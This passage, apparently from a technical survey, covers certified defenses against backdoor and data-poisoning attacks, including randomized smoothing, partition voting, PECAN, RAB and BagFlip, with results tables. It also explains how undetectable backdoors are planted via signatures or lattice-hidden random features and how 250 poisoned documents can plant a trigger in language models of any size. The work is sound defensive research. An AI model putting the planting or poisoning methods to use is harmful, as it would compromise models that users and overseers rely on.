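The table shows their results on CIFAR-10. Each row is one network, and the columns from 0.25 onward give certified accuracy at that radius.

| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
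| 1.0 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

The zeros come from the limit of 3.8σ. At σ = 0.25, for instance, no image can have a certified radius of 1.0.

Salman and colleagues improved these results by training against attacks on the vote itself. At each step, they looked for the small change that most reduced the correct class's average score over noisy copies. With extra unlabeled images, certified accuracy rose from 22% to 40% at radius 1.0 and from 4% to 17% at radius 2.25, which is still short of the patch. Always answering "airplane" would score 10% at any radius, so 17% is only modestly better than a constant answer, and 4% is worse. These figures are from 2019, so they are better evidence of how accuracy falls with the radius than of the best accuracy now possible.

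Even so, smoothed networks compare well with recent Lipschitz networks at the perturbation sizes that matter for triggers. One of Salman and colleagues' networks had a certified accuracy of 68.2% at radius 0.435, compared with 55.8% at 0.42 for the best LipNeXt. On ImageNet at radius 1, Cohen and colleagues reached 37% on a sample of 500 images, and the largest LipNeXt reached 22.4%. LipNeXt certifies an image in a single run with no chance of error, whereas smoothing needs about 100,000 runs.

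### Large images and faint patterns

The radius formula doesn't contain the number of pixels, but the L2 size of a trigger often depends on it. If a pattern is spread evenly over d values, an L2 radius of r covers shifts of up to r/√d per value. A radius of 1 therefore covers shifts of up to 4.6 brightness steps out of 255 on a CIFAR-10 image, but less than one step on a 224 by 224 color image. A tighter proof can't enlarge the radius for Gaussian noise, because Cohen and colleagues prove that the vote shares alone can guarantee the prediction only against changes within that L2 ball.

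High resolution has a compensating advantage, because averaging each 2 by 2 block of pixels halves the noise. An image with twice the width and height can therefore tolerate twice the σ. Cohen and colleagues prove that for any smoothed classifier on small images, there is a smoothed classifier on the larger images that gives the same answers with twice the radius.

Whether this helps depends on whether the attacker enlarges the patch along with the image. If the patch keeps the same share of the image, its L2 size doubles too, and the defender gains nothing. The 21 by 21 patch on a 224 by 224 image has a size of about 18, so defending against it takes a σ of at least 4.8, far beyond the brightness range. If the patch stays at 3 by 3 pixels, its size stays at 2.6. Salman and colleagues' best ImageNet result at the larger radius of 3.5 was 17%, on a task where random guessing succeeds 0.1%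 of the time, so smoothing can protect some large photographs against a small sticker.

### Smoothing a network that already has a trigger

Suppose a user downloads a backdoored network and smooths it with σ = 0.5, and the network answers "cat" on 99% of the noisy copies of a clean cat. The single-pixel trigger can lower this share to 90% at worst, so the vote doesn't change. For the patch, the same formula gives a worst case of 0.2%, so the guarantee doesn't rule out a changed vote.

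An attacker can ensure that the prediction flips. Along the patch's own direction, the centers of the clean and patched clouds are 2.6/0.5 = 5.2 standard deviations apart. A rule with its threshold halfway between them correctly detects the patch in 99.5% of the noisy patched copies and wrongly detects it in 0.5% of the clean ones. A network trained on noisy patched images could learn this rule, and its trigger would remain almost as effective after the vote.

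The pixel trigger moves the cloud of noisy copies by only about one standard deviation, so the best possible rule for telling copies with the trigger from copies without it is right about 70% of the time. A network built around this rule could still flip the vote, but "cat" and "airplane" could not both get more than about 70% of the votes on their respective images. The close votes would be a visible sign of the trigger. A certificate against a trigger of this size requires 85% of the votes, so a user who accepts only answers with such a certificate will never accept one that the trigger caused.

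Noise easily disables some triggers even though their L2 size is hard to determine. Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *CBD*, trained 20 networks on German traffic signs and 20 on photographed house numbers, all with WaNet triggers, which warp the image slightly. With a majority vote over 1,024 noisy copies, the attack success rate fell quickly as σ grew, without a clear loss of accuracy at small σ. This result is experimental and covers only one attack, and an attacker who expected noise could train for it.

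A downloaded network was usually trained with little noise, so smoothing it directly may reduce its accuracy too much. Denoised Smoothing avoids retraining by putting a second network in front of the first to remove the noise. The certificate is still valid because the proof applies to the two combined as a single network.

### A guarantee for a model from an untrusted trainer

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a user who hands the training of a model to a company that may be malicious. In their example, a bank buys a model for approving loans, and the company secretly knows how to change a few digits of any application so that the model approves it.

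The paper proves that averaging over noise can neutralize such a backdoor. The theorem concerns a model h that outputs a number, with no majority vote. Let f* be the true function that h is meant to approximate, and let h̃(x) be the average of h over Gaussian noise of scale σ around x. The assumptions are these:

- The outputs of h and f* lie between −1 and 1.
- f* has a Lipschitz constant L in the L2 norm.
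- The inputs come from a uniform distribution over some region of d-dimensional space with a finite volume greater than zero.

For any σ above zero, the theorem then gives two results:

|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) × ‖x − y‖

average error of h̃ ≤ average error of h + 2Lσ√d

The first inequality limits what a trigger can do. It relies only on the limit on the outputs of h, so it holds however maliciously the company built the model. The proof sets all the functions to zero outside the region, so the inequality applies to pairs of inputs inside it. The constant e√2, about 3.8, is larger than necessary. The proof of a simpler lemma by Salman and colleagues works for the same range of outputs and gives a constant of about 0.8.

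The second inequality limits how much averaging can reduce accuracy, but it relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that inputs are uniformly distributed over a region, and photographs are not. The term 2Lσ√d is also large for images. With values from 0 to 1, no two images are more than √d apart, so if f* reaches both −1 and 1 somewhere, L√d must be at least 2 and the added error at least 4σ. At σ = 0.5 the added error is at least 2, which is the largest error possible, so the inequality gives no useful bound. The paper illustrates the theorem with binary inputs and an L of at most d^(−3/4). With 3,072 binary values per input, any two outputs of the true function could then differ by at most 0.13.

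Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the user doesn't have to rely on the second inequality, because the limit on triggers holds without it and the user can measure the accuracy of h̃ on clean data. The number of runs needed for the averaging doesn't depend on d. By the paper's formula, about 152,000 runs bring the estimate within 0.01 of the true average with 99.9% confidence.

Choosing σ remains a problem because a company that knows its value can plant a much larger trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues explain how to use error-correcting codes to make such a trigger resist the noise. The user can respond by increasing σ, but if σ is too large, the model becomes useless even on clean inputs.

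### When the model itself looks clean

Neutralizing a backdoor without finding it matters because the same paper proves that finding it can be practically impossible. One of its constructions works on any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a check that determines the model's output whenever one part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. Finding even one input on which the backdoored model's output differs from the original's would require forging a signature. Someone who already has triggered examples still can't make a new one. But a person who reads the network's weights may notice the signature check, since the construction doesn't try to hide it.

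A second construction withstands even a full inspection of the weights and the training data. It uses a simple network that computes many features of the form cos(2π(g·x + b)), each with a random vector g, and adds them up with learned weights. The company picks a secret vector k and draws each g so that g·k is almost exactly a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle, plus some whole cycles, which changes the sign of every feature and of the answer. The company can follow the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. Telling these vectors from ordinary random ones would require solving lattice problems that the paper assumes to be hard even for quantum computers.

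Smoothing gets around this result because it replaces the function the user relies on, so nobody needs to decide whether the original had a backdoor. A valid certificate on the network itself is also consistent with the result. If honest training always produced networks with an efficiently checkable radius larger than the trigger, a working backdoor would fail the check and so be detected. Backdoors that no efficient test can find are therefore possible only where such certificates are missing or too small to cover the trigger.

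### Detecting triggers that survive noise

Xiang and colleagues use noise to test a whole model for a backdoor. If a small trigger makes the model classify a cat image as "airplane" and still works under noise, then the model also classifies most noisy copies of the triggered image as "airplane". Because the clean cat image is close to the triggered one, the model should classify some of its noisy copies as "airplane" too. The same applies to images of dogs and ships.

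The test takes one correctly classified image from each class and runs the network on 1,024 noisy copies of each image. For each class, it calculates the share of each image's copies that the network assigns to that class, then averages these shares across the images. The highest average is the test statistic. In a clean network with ten classes, each image's copies should mostly get that image's own label, so every class averages about 10%. If the network classifies 40% of the copies of the nine other images as airplanes, the average for "airplane" is 46%. To establish a baseline, the user trains up to 100 comparison models with the same architecture as the suspect model on a small set of clean data. The test flags the suspect model if its statistic is higher than nearly all of theirs.

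The guarantee uses the smoothing formula in reverse. Suppose the trigger has size at most s and works on at least a share π of the noisy copies of every triggered test image. The attacker's class must then receive at least a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(π) − s/σ) of the noisy copies of every clean test image. If this share exceeds the alarm threshold, the test is certain to detect the backdoor, apart from errors in estimating the shares. With π = 0.95 and σ = 1, a trigger of size 0.75 guarantees a share of 81%, well above any sensible threshold. A patch of size 2.6 guarantees only 17%, which is hard to distinguish from the normal 10%.

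Xiang and colleagues created 50 attacks for each of four datasets, with random patterns of L2 size up to 0.75 and attack success rates of at least 90%. Certified detection is the share of attacks that meet the condition for guaranteed detection.

| Dataset | Certified detection | Actual detection | False alarms on clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| House numbers | 84% | 100% | 0% |
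| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet | 40% | 72% | 10% |

These are the best results over several settings of the test. Against a patch trigger like that of Gu and colleagues, certified detection was only 15% on traffic signs, 65% on house numbers and 25% on CIFAR-10, which the paper attributes to the size of the patch. Actual detection was higher, at 90%, 95% and 75%, but in that experiment the test raised an alarm on 25% of the clean CIFAR-10 models. This may be because the test discarded the highest fifth of the comparison models' scores to increase sensitivity. The paper's theory allows a false alarm rate of about 24% at that setting.

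A user can't check whether a real attack meets the condition, because that would require knowing the trigger. If the test raises no alarm, the user can conclude that no trigger is both small enough and robust enough to meet the condition. The analysis assumes a single trigger with a single target class. It allows the attacker full control of the training, but an attacker can evade the test with a large trigger or a fragile one. WaNet evades it because noise disrupts the trigger, which is also why a vote over noisy copies stops the attack. A backdoor that no efficient test can find must evade this test too, unless the test also raises the alarm on clean models from the same training procedure.

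### Making a hidden trigger visible

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, use smoothing to find triggers that work. A simple gradient search on a backdoored network often misses the backdoor, as Abad and colleagues found, and the changes it produces tend to look like meaningless noise. Searches on a smoothed network instead produce changes that a person can interpret, so Sun and colleagues search a smoothed copy and use what they find against the original:

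1. Build the smoothed copy with Denoised Smoothing.
2. Search for large changes, with an L2 size of 20 or 60, that make the copy misclassify ordinary test images.
3. Look at the altered images for dense spots of unusual color.
4. Cut out such a spot, or make a plain square in its color, and paste it onto other images as a trigger for the original network.

In one demonstration, the researchers trained networks to tell pandas from airplanes and planted 30-by-30-pixel triggers. The altered panda images showed spots in colors related to the trigger, except when the trigger was random noise. A clean network produced far fewer spots. In experiments on ImageNet and TrojAI, a collection of deliberately poisoned networks, the new triggers worked about as well as the original or better, and the procedure did not break clean networks. It needs neither the original trigger nor the training data.

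The method depends on a person's judgment about which spots look suspicious. Sun and colleagues consider this an advantage, since an attacker could learn to fool an automatic detector, but they acknowledge that their own expertise may have biased the results. They also had other users try the method, with promising results. The method searches for patches, so it does not directly apply to triggers that warp the image, apply a photo filter or faintly blend in another picture. Failing to find a trigger does not prove that the network has none.

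Sun and colleagues conclude that a poisoned classifier has no secret backdoor, because anyone with access to it can find a trigger that works. Their evidence supports this for patches that a network learns from poisoned data, but not for planted triggers in general, since the signature construction gives a backdoor that only the key holder can use.

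## Splitting the training data and taking a vote

The guarantees so far restrict how a trained model can respond to its input, and most cover only triggers up to a certain size. A defender who controls the training can instead restrict how the model responds to its training data. The resulting guarantee covers triggers of any size, but only up to a certain number of poisoned examples.

### One vote for each part of the data

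Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training data into k parts and train a separate model on each:

1. Compute a whole number from each training example, divide it by k and use the remainder to choose the example's part. For images, the number is the sum of the pixel values.
2. Train one model on each part, using nothing from the other parts.
3. Run all k models on a new input and return the class with the most votes. If classes tie, return the one that comes first in the dataset's list of classes.

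Adding or removing one training example changes one part, so it changes one model and at most one vote. For this to hold, an example's part must depend only on the example itself. If the program assigned images to parts in turn, one extra image at the start would move every later image to a different part and could change all the models. Training on the same part must also always produce the same model, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples and fix the random seeds.

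Suppose k is 250, and a picture gets 150 votes for "cat", 60 for "airplane" and 40 for other classes. At worst, each poisoned example turns one "cat" vote into an "airplane" vote, which shrinks the lead of 90 by two. After 44 poisoned examples, "cat" still wins by 106 to 104. After 45, the vote is tied at 105. Ties go to the class that comes first in CIFAR-10's list, which here is "airplane", so the certificate covers 44 poisoned examples. If "cat" came first, it would cover 45. In general, fewer than g/2 poisoned examples cannot overturn a lead of g votes, whichever class wins ties.

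Altering an existing image counts as two changes, because it can remove the image from one part and add it to another. The same vote therefore certifies the picture against 44 added images but only 22 altered ones. The proof already assumes that an attacker can choose pixel values that send each poisoned image to a different part.

The result is a Lipschitz bound with respect to the training set rather than the input. If the distance between two training sets is the number of additions and removals of examples needed to turn one into the other, the lead has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2 for any kind of model. Dividing the lead by 2 gives the radius.

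### Any trigger, but on the same input

The proof holds whatever the poisoned examples contain. Suppose an attacker adds 30 photos of cats in sunglasses, all labeled "airplane". These photos can influence at most 30 of the 250 models. If the ensemble labels a new photo of a cat in sunglasses "cat" with a lead of more than 60 votes, it would have given the same answer without the poisoned photos. The same holds if the trigger warps the whole image, or is a topic or a date in a text. The size of the trigger doesn't matter here, whereas a pair of sunglasses changes a photo by far more than any L2 radius that a Lipschitz bound or randomized smoothing has certified on photographs.

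Like other certificates that limit changes to the training data, this one compares predictions on the same input, with the trigger present both times. To guarantee that the triggered photo gets the label that the clean photo deserves, the defender must also assume that the trigger doesn't fool models trained on clean data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states this assumption and counts hidden triggers among the attacks that voting stops. *PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) doesn't make the assumption, and classifies partition voting as a defense only against attacks without triggers.

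The assumption can fail in practice. Zhang and colleagues tested partition voting on EMBER, a malware dataset with 600,000 training files, using the attack by Severi and colleagues described earlier. The attacker altered 600 harmless training files, and the trigger changed three features of each piece of malware. A certificate against 600 altered files has to cover 1,200 changes, which requires a lead of 2,400 votes. With 3,000 models and two classes, at least 2,700 models have to vote for the same class.

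Even with this strict requirement, the vote gave a certified wrong answer on 33.9% of the malware with the trigger. The certificate covers the whole attack, so an ensemble trained without the poisoning would have made the same mistakes. Some of them are unrelated to the trigger, since each model learned from only about 200 files and the vote also gave a certified wrong answer on 15.7% of ordinary test files. The rest presumably occur because the trigger's changes to a file cause errors even in a model trained without it. When the trigger changed only one feature, the vote was wrong on 25.2% of the malware, compared with 15.8% for a single undefended network.

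### Certified numbers on CIFAR-10

With more parts, the winning class can lead by more votes, so the certificate can cover more changes to the training data, but each model has less data to learn from. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's individual models averaged 56% accuracy with 50 parts, 35% with 250 and 23% with 1,000. Voting raised accuracy to 70%, 56% and 45%. With 50 parts, half the test images were classified correctly and would still have been if any nine training images had been added or removed.

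In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), Wang, Levine and Feizi increased these numbers by using each example several times. They cut the data into k × d parts and send each part to d of k × d models. Each model still gets 1/k of the data, and each example still reaches 1/k of the models, but those models now form a fixed group whose votes the defender can inspect. A poisoned example can't do much harm if half of its group already votes "airplane". The certificate calculates the damage each group could do and adds up the worst cases, so it doesn't have to assume every affected model voted "cat".

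The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for different numbers of added or removed images. Some entries are zero because more than k/2 changes can overturn even a unanimous vote.

| Method | Models | Clean accuracy | 10 changes | 20 changes | 50 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition voting, k = 50 | 50 | 70.2% | 46.4% | 19.4% | 0% |
| Finite aggregation, k = 50 | 1,600 | 70.4% | 50.3% | 19.9% | 0% |
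| Partition voting, k = 250 | 250 | 55.8% | 44.3% | 34.0% | 13.6% |
| Finite aggregation, k = 250 | 4,000 | 55.9% | 46.5% | 37.6% | 15.8% |

The gains are modest, given that they require 16 or 32 times as many models. All these figures also assume that the attacker can choose a new set of poisoned images for every test image, whereas a real attacker has to commit to one set. Wang and colleagues give the example of a poisoning budget that could change either of two predictions but never both at once. Certified accuracy is then 0%, although at least one of the two predictions will always be right. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, calculate how many predictions one set of poisoned examples can change at once. This is more relevant to hidden triggers, because an attacker usually wants a trigger to work on many inputs.

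Bagging, an older technique, draws the training sets at random. In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) prove that it also provides a certificate. Suppose each model trains on 500 random draws from 50,000 images, and an attacker has altered ten of the images. About 90.5% of such samples contain none of the ten, so the attack can change any class's expected share of the vote by at most 9.5 percentage points. A class that leads by more than 19 points therefore still wins. Jia and colleagues derive the best possible threshold for an arbitrary training method. Later schemes combine bagging with noise. As in randomized smoothing, the defender can only estimate the vote shares, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Wang and colleagues report that bagging and a similar random scheme certify less than 40% of CIFAR-10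 test images against ten poisoned examples and less than 25% against twenty, below the best partition results in the table.

A scheme much better than partition voting may not exist. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), Wang, Levine and Feizi propose that if accurate prediction takes n clean examples, a training set of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. Partition voting would then be within a constant factor of the optimum, provided that its models learn from as few examples as possible. The results on handwritten digits, which are easy to learn, are consistent with this. Levine and Feizi divided 60,000 digits among 1,200 models and still reached 95.9% accuracy, with half the test images certified against 448 changes to the training set.

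If the conjecture is right, the way to improve the certificates is to use models that can learn from less data. Levine and Feizi show how much this can help when the attacker can change only labels. In their variant for this case, all the models share features learned from the unlabeled images, and only the labels are divided among them. With 1,000 parts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.0%, and the predictions for half the test images withstood 392 changed labels. This variant is useful against some semantic triggers, because a dishonest labeler could plant one by relabeling photos that already contain a particular object. It gives no protection if the attacker can also add or alter images.

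### Adding a certificate to each vote

PECAN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, drops the assumption that the trigger doesn't fool clean models. As before, it trains one model on each part, but it also tries to prove that no trigger within a stated size would change that model's vote on the input. Models without such a proof count as abstaining, and the certificate must hold even if the attacker controls all of them.

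Let N₁ be the number of models with a proven vote for the winner, N₂ the number with a proven vote for the runner-up, and N₃ the number of abstentions. After r poisoned examples, the winner keeps at least N₁ − r votes, and the runner-up has at most N₂ + N₃ + r. The winner is therefore safe as long as

2r < N₁ − N₂ − N₃.

In the earlier example, suppose that 120 of the 150 "cat" votes and 50 of the 60 "airplane" votes have a proof, and that 50 models abstain in all. The right-hand side is 20, so the certificate covers nine poisoned examples instead of 44. In return, it guarantees that the triggered picture gets the same label that models trained on clean data would give the clean picture.

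The next table compares this method with others on the malware attack that changes three features. Isolation Forest filters unusual files out of the training data. Feature Partition Aggregation divides the features, rather than the training files, among the models, so three changed features can affect at most three models.

| Defense | Wrong on malware with the trigger | No answer on malware with the trigger | Correct on ordinary files |
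|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 0% | 98.4% |
| Isolation Forest | 28.7% | 0% | 94.2% |
| Partition voting | 33.9% | 24.2% | 79.1% |
| Input certificate on a single network | 6.6% | 64.5% | 62.0% |
| PECAN | 2.2% | 68.4% | 42.4% |
| Feature Partition Aggregation | 0.7% | 65.0% | 76.4% |

PECAN made few mistakes, mostly because it abstained. When Zhang and colleagues required a prediction for every file, it misclassified 25.5% of the malware with the trigger, only slightly better than the filter. The filter had removed 73,961 training files, including 146 of the 600 poisoned ones.

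The row for a single network shows how much of the protection comes from the input certificate alone. The vote adds protection against poisoning that makes a network give wrong outputs even without the trigger.

Feature Partition Aggregation did best on this attack, but it needs small groups of features to be informative. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with an 8 by 8 patch, each of its models received only four pixels, and the method abstained on every image. It also doesn't cover attackers who add training examples or change labels.

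PECAN's guarantee again depends on the size of the trigger. The malware certificates cover changes to three features, and a large or semantic trigger would leave most models without a proof. Certification can also be slow. Checking one TinyImageNet picture on 100 ResNets took 42 minutes with one of the stronger certifiers.

### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

Many published attacks on CIFAR-10 use far more poison than these certificates cover. Abad and colleagues altered 10% of the training images, or 5,000 images, which counts as 10,000 changes. A certificate against that many changes would take more than 20,000 models, each trained on two or three images. But attacks can succeed with much less poison. Zhang and colleagues put the 8 by 8 patch in 20 of the 10,000 images in the two-class dataset, and an undefended network misclassified 95.5% of the test images that carried it.

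For language models, the number of poisoned documents an attack needs appears to depend little on the size of the training set. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the phrase. The attack did not work with 100 such documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

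Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success rate, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. These are simple behaviors, and the researchers did not test whether triggers learned in pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

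Certifying an answer against 250 added documents requires a lead of more than 500 votes, and therefore more than 500 separately trained models. With 600 models and two possible answers, at least 551 would have to agree. The largest models in the study trained on 260 billion tokens. Split among 500 models, that is 520 million tokens each. At the study's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, this is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth of the original size. The defender would have to replace one capable model with hundreds of very weak ones, and would also need a way for them to vote on free-form text.

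The certificate is probably very pessimistic, because it assumes that a single document can take over a whole model, while 100 documents were not enough in the experiments. It protects a lead of 100 votes against 49 documents, but an attacker has to capture about 50 models to overturn that lead. If each model takes 100 to 250 documents, the attack needs 5,000 to 12,500. Nobody has proved such a figure, and the smallest model in the study had 600 million parameters, so weaker models might be easier to capture. One document might also be enough to change the vote of a model that was already close to switching.

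Another approach certifies a single ordinary training run, without a vote. *Abstract Gradient Training* does this by calculating the range of values each weight could reach under poisoning, and describes the method as a complement to voting. These ranges can become too wide to be useful. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) calculate the worst case exactly in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, but so far only for small linear models.

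### Triggers that reach every model

Voting fails if the trigger gets into most of the models, and an attacker who controls the training can put it there. A malicious contractor could plant the same trigger in all 250 models, which would then vote unanimously for "airplane" and produce the largest possible certified radius. Even if the training is honest, a trigger planted in a downloaded network can survive in every model trained from it. A trigger survived in this way when Gu and colleagues retrained a traffic-sign detector.

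Poison can also reach most of the parts through the data itself. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public dataset for pretraining language models. This is over a thousand times the share of poisoned tokens in their largest model's training data. A defender could put all of a website's pages in the same part, so that only one model trains on them. The certificate would then count poisoned websites instead of poisoned pages. Wikipedia could influence only one vote, but the other models would have to learn without it.

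## Adding noise to the training data as well as the input

A vote among models trained on separate parts of the data fails once poisoned examples reach most of the parts. If the trigger is small, the defender can instead make many noisy copies of the whole training set, train a model on each and take a majority vote. This can work even if every model is trained on poisoned examples, as long as the noise is strong enough to mask the changes made to them. If the defender also adds noise to the test image, one certificate can cover a trigger in both the training data and the test image.

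### Training and prediction as one function

The randomized smoothing proof for a single image treats the network as a function from images to labels and uses only how often each label comes up under noise. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2020) applies the same proof to a function that takes the whole training set and the test image as input and outputs the label that a model trained on that set gives to that image.

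They tested this on handwritten ones and sevens, with every pixel set to black or white. In each of 10,000 runs, they flipped each training pixel, training label and test pixel with 10% probability, then trained a small network on the 100 noisy training images. For 36% of the test digits, the networks' vote was correct and certified against any two changes to these pixels and labels.

The limit of two changes applies to the whole attack. An attacker who changes one pixel in one training image and the same pixel in the test image has reached the limit and can't also change the label. About half the digits are ones, so a program that always answers "1" would have a certified accuracy of about 50% against any number of changes.

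Certifying more changes is difficult because the required majority rises quickly. At this noise level, one change requires about 94.4% of the votes, two require about 99.4%, and three require slightly more than 99.93%. Even 10,000 unanimous votes can't establish a majority that large with 99.9% confidence. Wang and colleagues concluded that the approach works in theory but that existing smoothing methods have limited effectiveness against backdoors.

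### RAB

Weber and colleagues proposed RAB the same year and published the final version in 2023. RAB uses Gaussian noise, which suits small changes to ordinary images better than flipping pixels does.

1. Make many copies of the training set and add fresh noise with standard deviation σ to every value in every image. Leave the labels alone.
2. Train one network on each copy.
3. Compute a hash of each trained network, which is a number determined by the contents of its file. Use it to generate one more noise pattern, and store that pattern with the network.
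4. To classify a test image, add each network's stored pattern to the image, run the network and count the votes.

The method uses stored patterns because networks trained only on noisy images do badly on clean ones. On ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, adding the patterns raised certified accuracy at small radii from about 20% to about 80%.

Let p be a lower bound on the winner's share of the votes and q an upper bound on the runner-up's. The certified radius is

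R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

With two classes, q is 1 − p and this becomes σ × Φ⁻¹(p), the formula for smoothing a single image. If the attacker added patterns δ₁, …, δᵣ to r training images, the certificate holds as long as

√(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δᵣ‖²) < R.

The left side is the combined size of the patterns, calculated as before. If the patterns in all r images have the same size, the left side equals that size times √r.

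Suppose an attacker adds the 3 by 3 patch, which has a size of 2.6, to 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The combined size of the change is 2.6 × √500, or about 58. With 1,000 models and 99.9% confidence, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only about 2.46σ, so σ would have to be at least 23.6 to cover this change. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so noise that large would destroy the images. Weber and colleagues used a σ of 0.2 on CIFAR-10, which limits the radius to 0.49. That is too small to cover changing the single pixel by 75/255 in one training image, a change of size 0.51.

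Their experiments therefore used much fainter triggers, with an L2 size of 0.1. A one-pixel trigger of this size shifts each color value by about 15 on a scale of 0 to 255. They also used very little training data, fine-tuning pretrained networks on 50 images, or 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. At σ = 0.2, the largest possible radius covers such a trigger on 24 images.

The table gives the results for the one-pixel trigger. The last three columns include only triggered test images that fooled an ordinary network, which therefore scores 0% on them. The other defenses remove suspicious images from the training data and offer no certificate.

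| Data | Clean accuracy, ordinary network | Clean accuracy, RAB | RAB correct on triggered images | RAB correct and certified | Best of three other defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 92.7% | 92.6% | 41.2% | 23.5% | 64.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.9% | 56.7% | 42.9% | 24.5% | 31.4% |
| ImageNette | 93.0% | 91.6% | 38.6% | 15.9% | 47.8% |

RAB reduced accuracy on clean images only slightly, but it failed on more than half of the triggered ones even though the trigger was very faint. The certificate also covers only the images used for fine-tuning, so it does not rule out a trigger already present in the pretrained weights.

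For k-nearest-neighbor classifiers, which label an input by a vote among the most similar training examples, RAB doesn't need to train any models. Weber and colleagues found a way to calculate the vote shares exactly in 2.5 seconds per input. On a table of email features, this method certified 36.4% of the triggered emails that had fooled an ordinary classifier. It certified less than 2% of the corresponding images on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, because comparing raw pixels is a poor way to recognize pictures.

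RAB adds equally strong noise to every image, although some images tolerate more noise than others. Cert-SSBD, a method from 2025, sets a separate noise level for each image. If the levels were fixed in advance, the only change to the proof would be to divide each pattern's size by its image's noise level before adding up the squares. An attacker who knew the levels would then poison the images with the least noise, so those images would determine the guarantee. The proof is harder when the level depends on the image, because altering the image can also alter its noise level.

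### What RAB's certificate proves

Write f(D, x) for the label that the vote gives to image x after training on data D. Let D′ be the poisoned data, D₀ the same data with the patterns removed, and x′ a test image carrying the trigger. RAB proves that

f(D′, x′) = f(D₀, x′).

If the attacker put the patch on 500 cat photos and labeled them "airplane", those photos have no patch in D₀ but are still labeled "airplane". The equality therefore doesn't show that the vote labels a patched cat "cat".

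A defender would usually prefer a stronger equality, of the kind that PECAN proves:

f(D′, x′) = f(D, x).

Here D is the original data and labels, and x is the test image without the trigger. Wang and colleagues also prove this equality for their two changes.

With Gaussian noise, covering the test trigger as well adds very little to the combined size once many training images are poisoned. With 500 patched training images, adding one patched test image raises the combined size from 2.6 × √500 to 2.6 × √501, both about 58. The general theorem behind RAB allows for a changed test image, but the certificate requires random noise on that image. RAB's stored patterns don't meet this requirement because each one is a fixed part of its trained network.

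To protect against changed labels, the defender has to add noise to the labels too, or use a method that limits the influence of a whole training example.

### Sampling the data before adding noise

RAB needs so much noise because every model trains on all the poisoned images. *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) instead draws a small random sample of k training examples for each model, with repeats allowed, as in bagging. It then randomly changes some of the feature values in these examples and in the test input, and can do the same with the labels.

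If 1% of the training images are poisoned and each model trains on 100 images drawn at random, 37% of these samples contain no poisoned images and 92% contain at most two. The noise therefore has to hide only a few triggers at a time, however large the training set is.

The certificate proves the stronger equality against an attacker who can change up to s features in each poisoned example and up to s in the test input. The proof groups the possible samples by how many poisoned examples they contain and by how much more closely the noisy values match the clean data than the poisoned data. Within each group, the ratio of a sample's probability under the clean data to its probability under the poisoned data is constant. The worst possible model gives the right answer on the groups where this ratio is highest, because those groups are relatively rare under the poisoned data.

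Zhang and colleagues compared BagFlip with RAB on two-class tasks, with one changed feature per image. On handwritten zeros and ones, BagFlip certified 91.9% of test images with 3% of the training data poisoned, while RAB certified none at 1.5%. On CIFAR-10's airplanes and birds, with 0.2% poisoned, RAB again certified none and BagFlip certified 29.2%, less than the 50% a classifier would get by always giving the same answer. On the full CIFAR-10 and on the malware dataset EMBER, BagFlip's certified radius against backdoors was almost zero.

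BagFlip's advantage over plain bagging depends on the trigger being small. When an attacker could change one pixel in each poisoned digit and could not change the test image, the best version of BagFlip certified 46.2% of handwritten digits with 1% of the training data poisoned, and bagging certified none. When the attacker could rewrite the poisoned digits completely, bagging did better. With noise that changed a fifth of the pixels, the certificate for eight changed pixels was almost the same as for unlimited changes, and even a 3 by 3 patch on a black-and-white digit can change nine.

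### Four separate limits

BagFlip counts changed features, so it doesn't benefit from knowing that each change is faint. Rose and Oprea combine sampling with Gaussian and other kinds of noise, and describe an attack by four limits:

- the number of poisoned training examples
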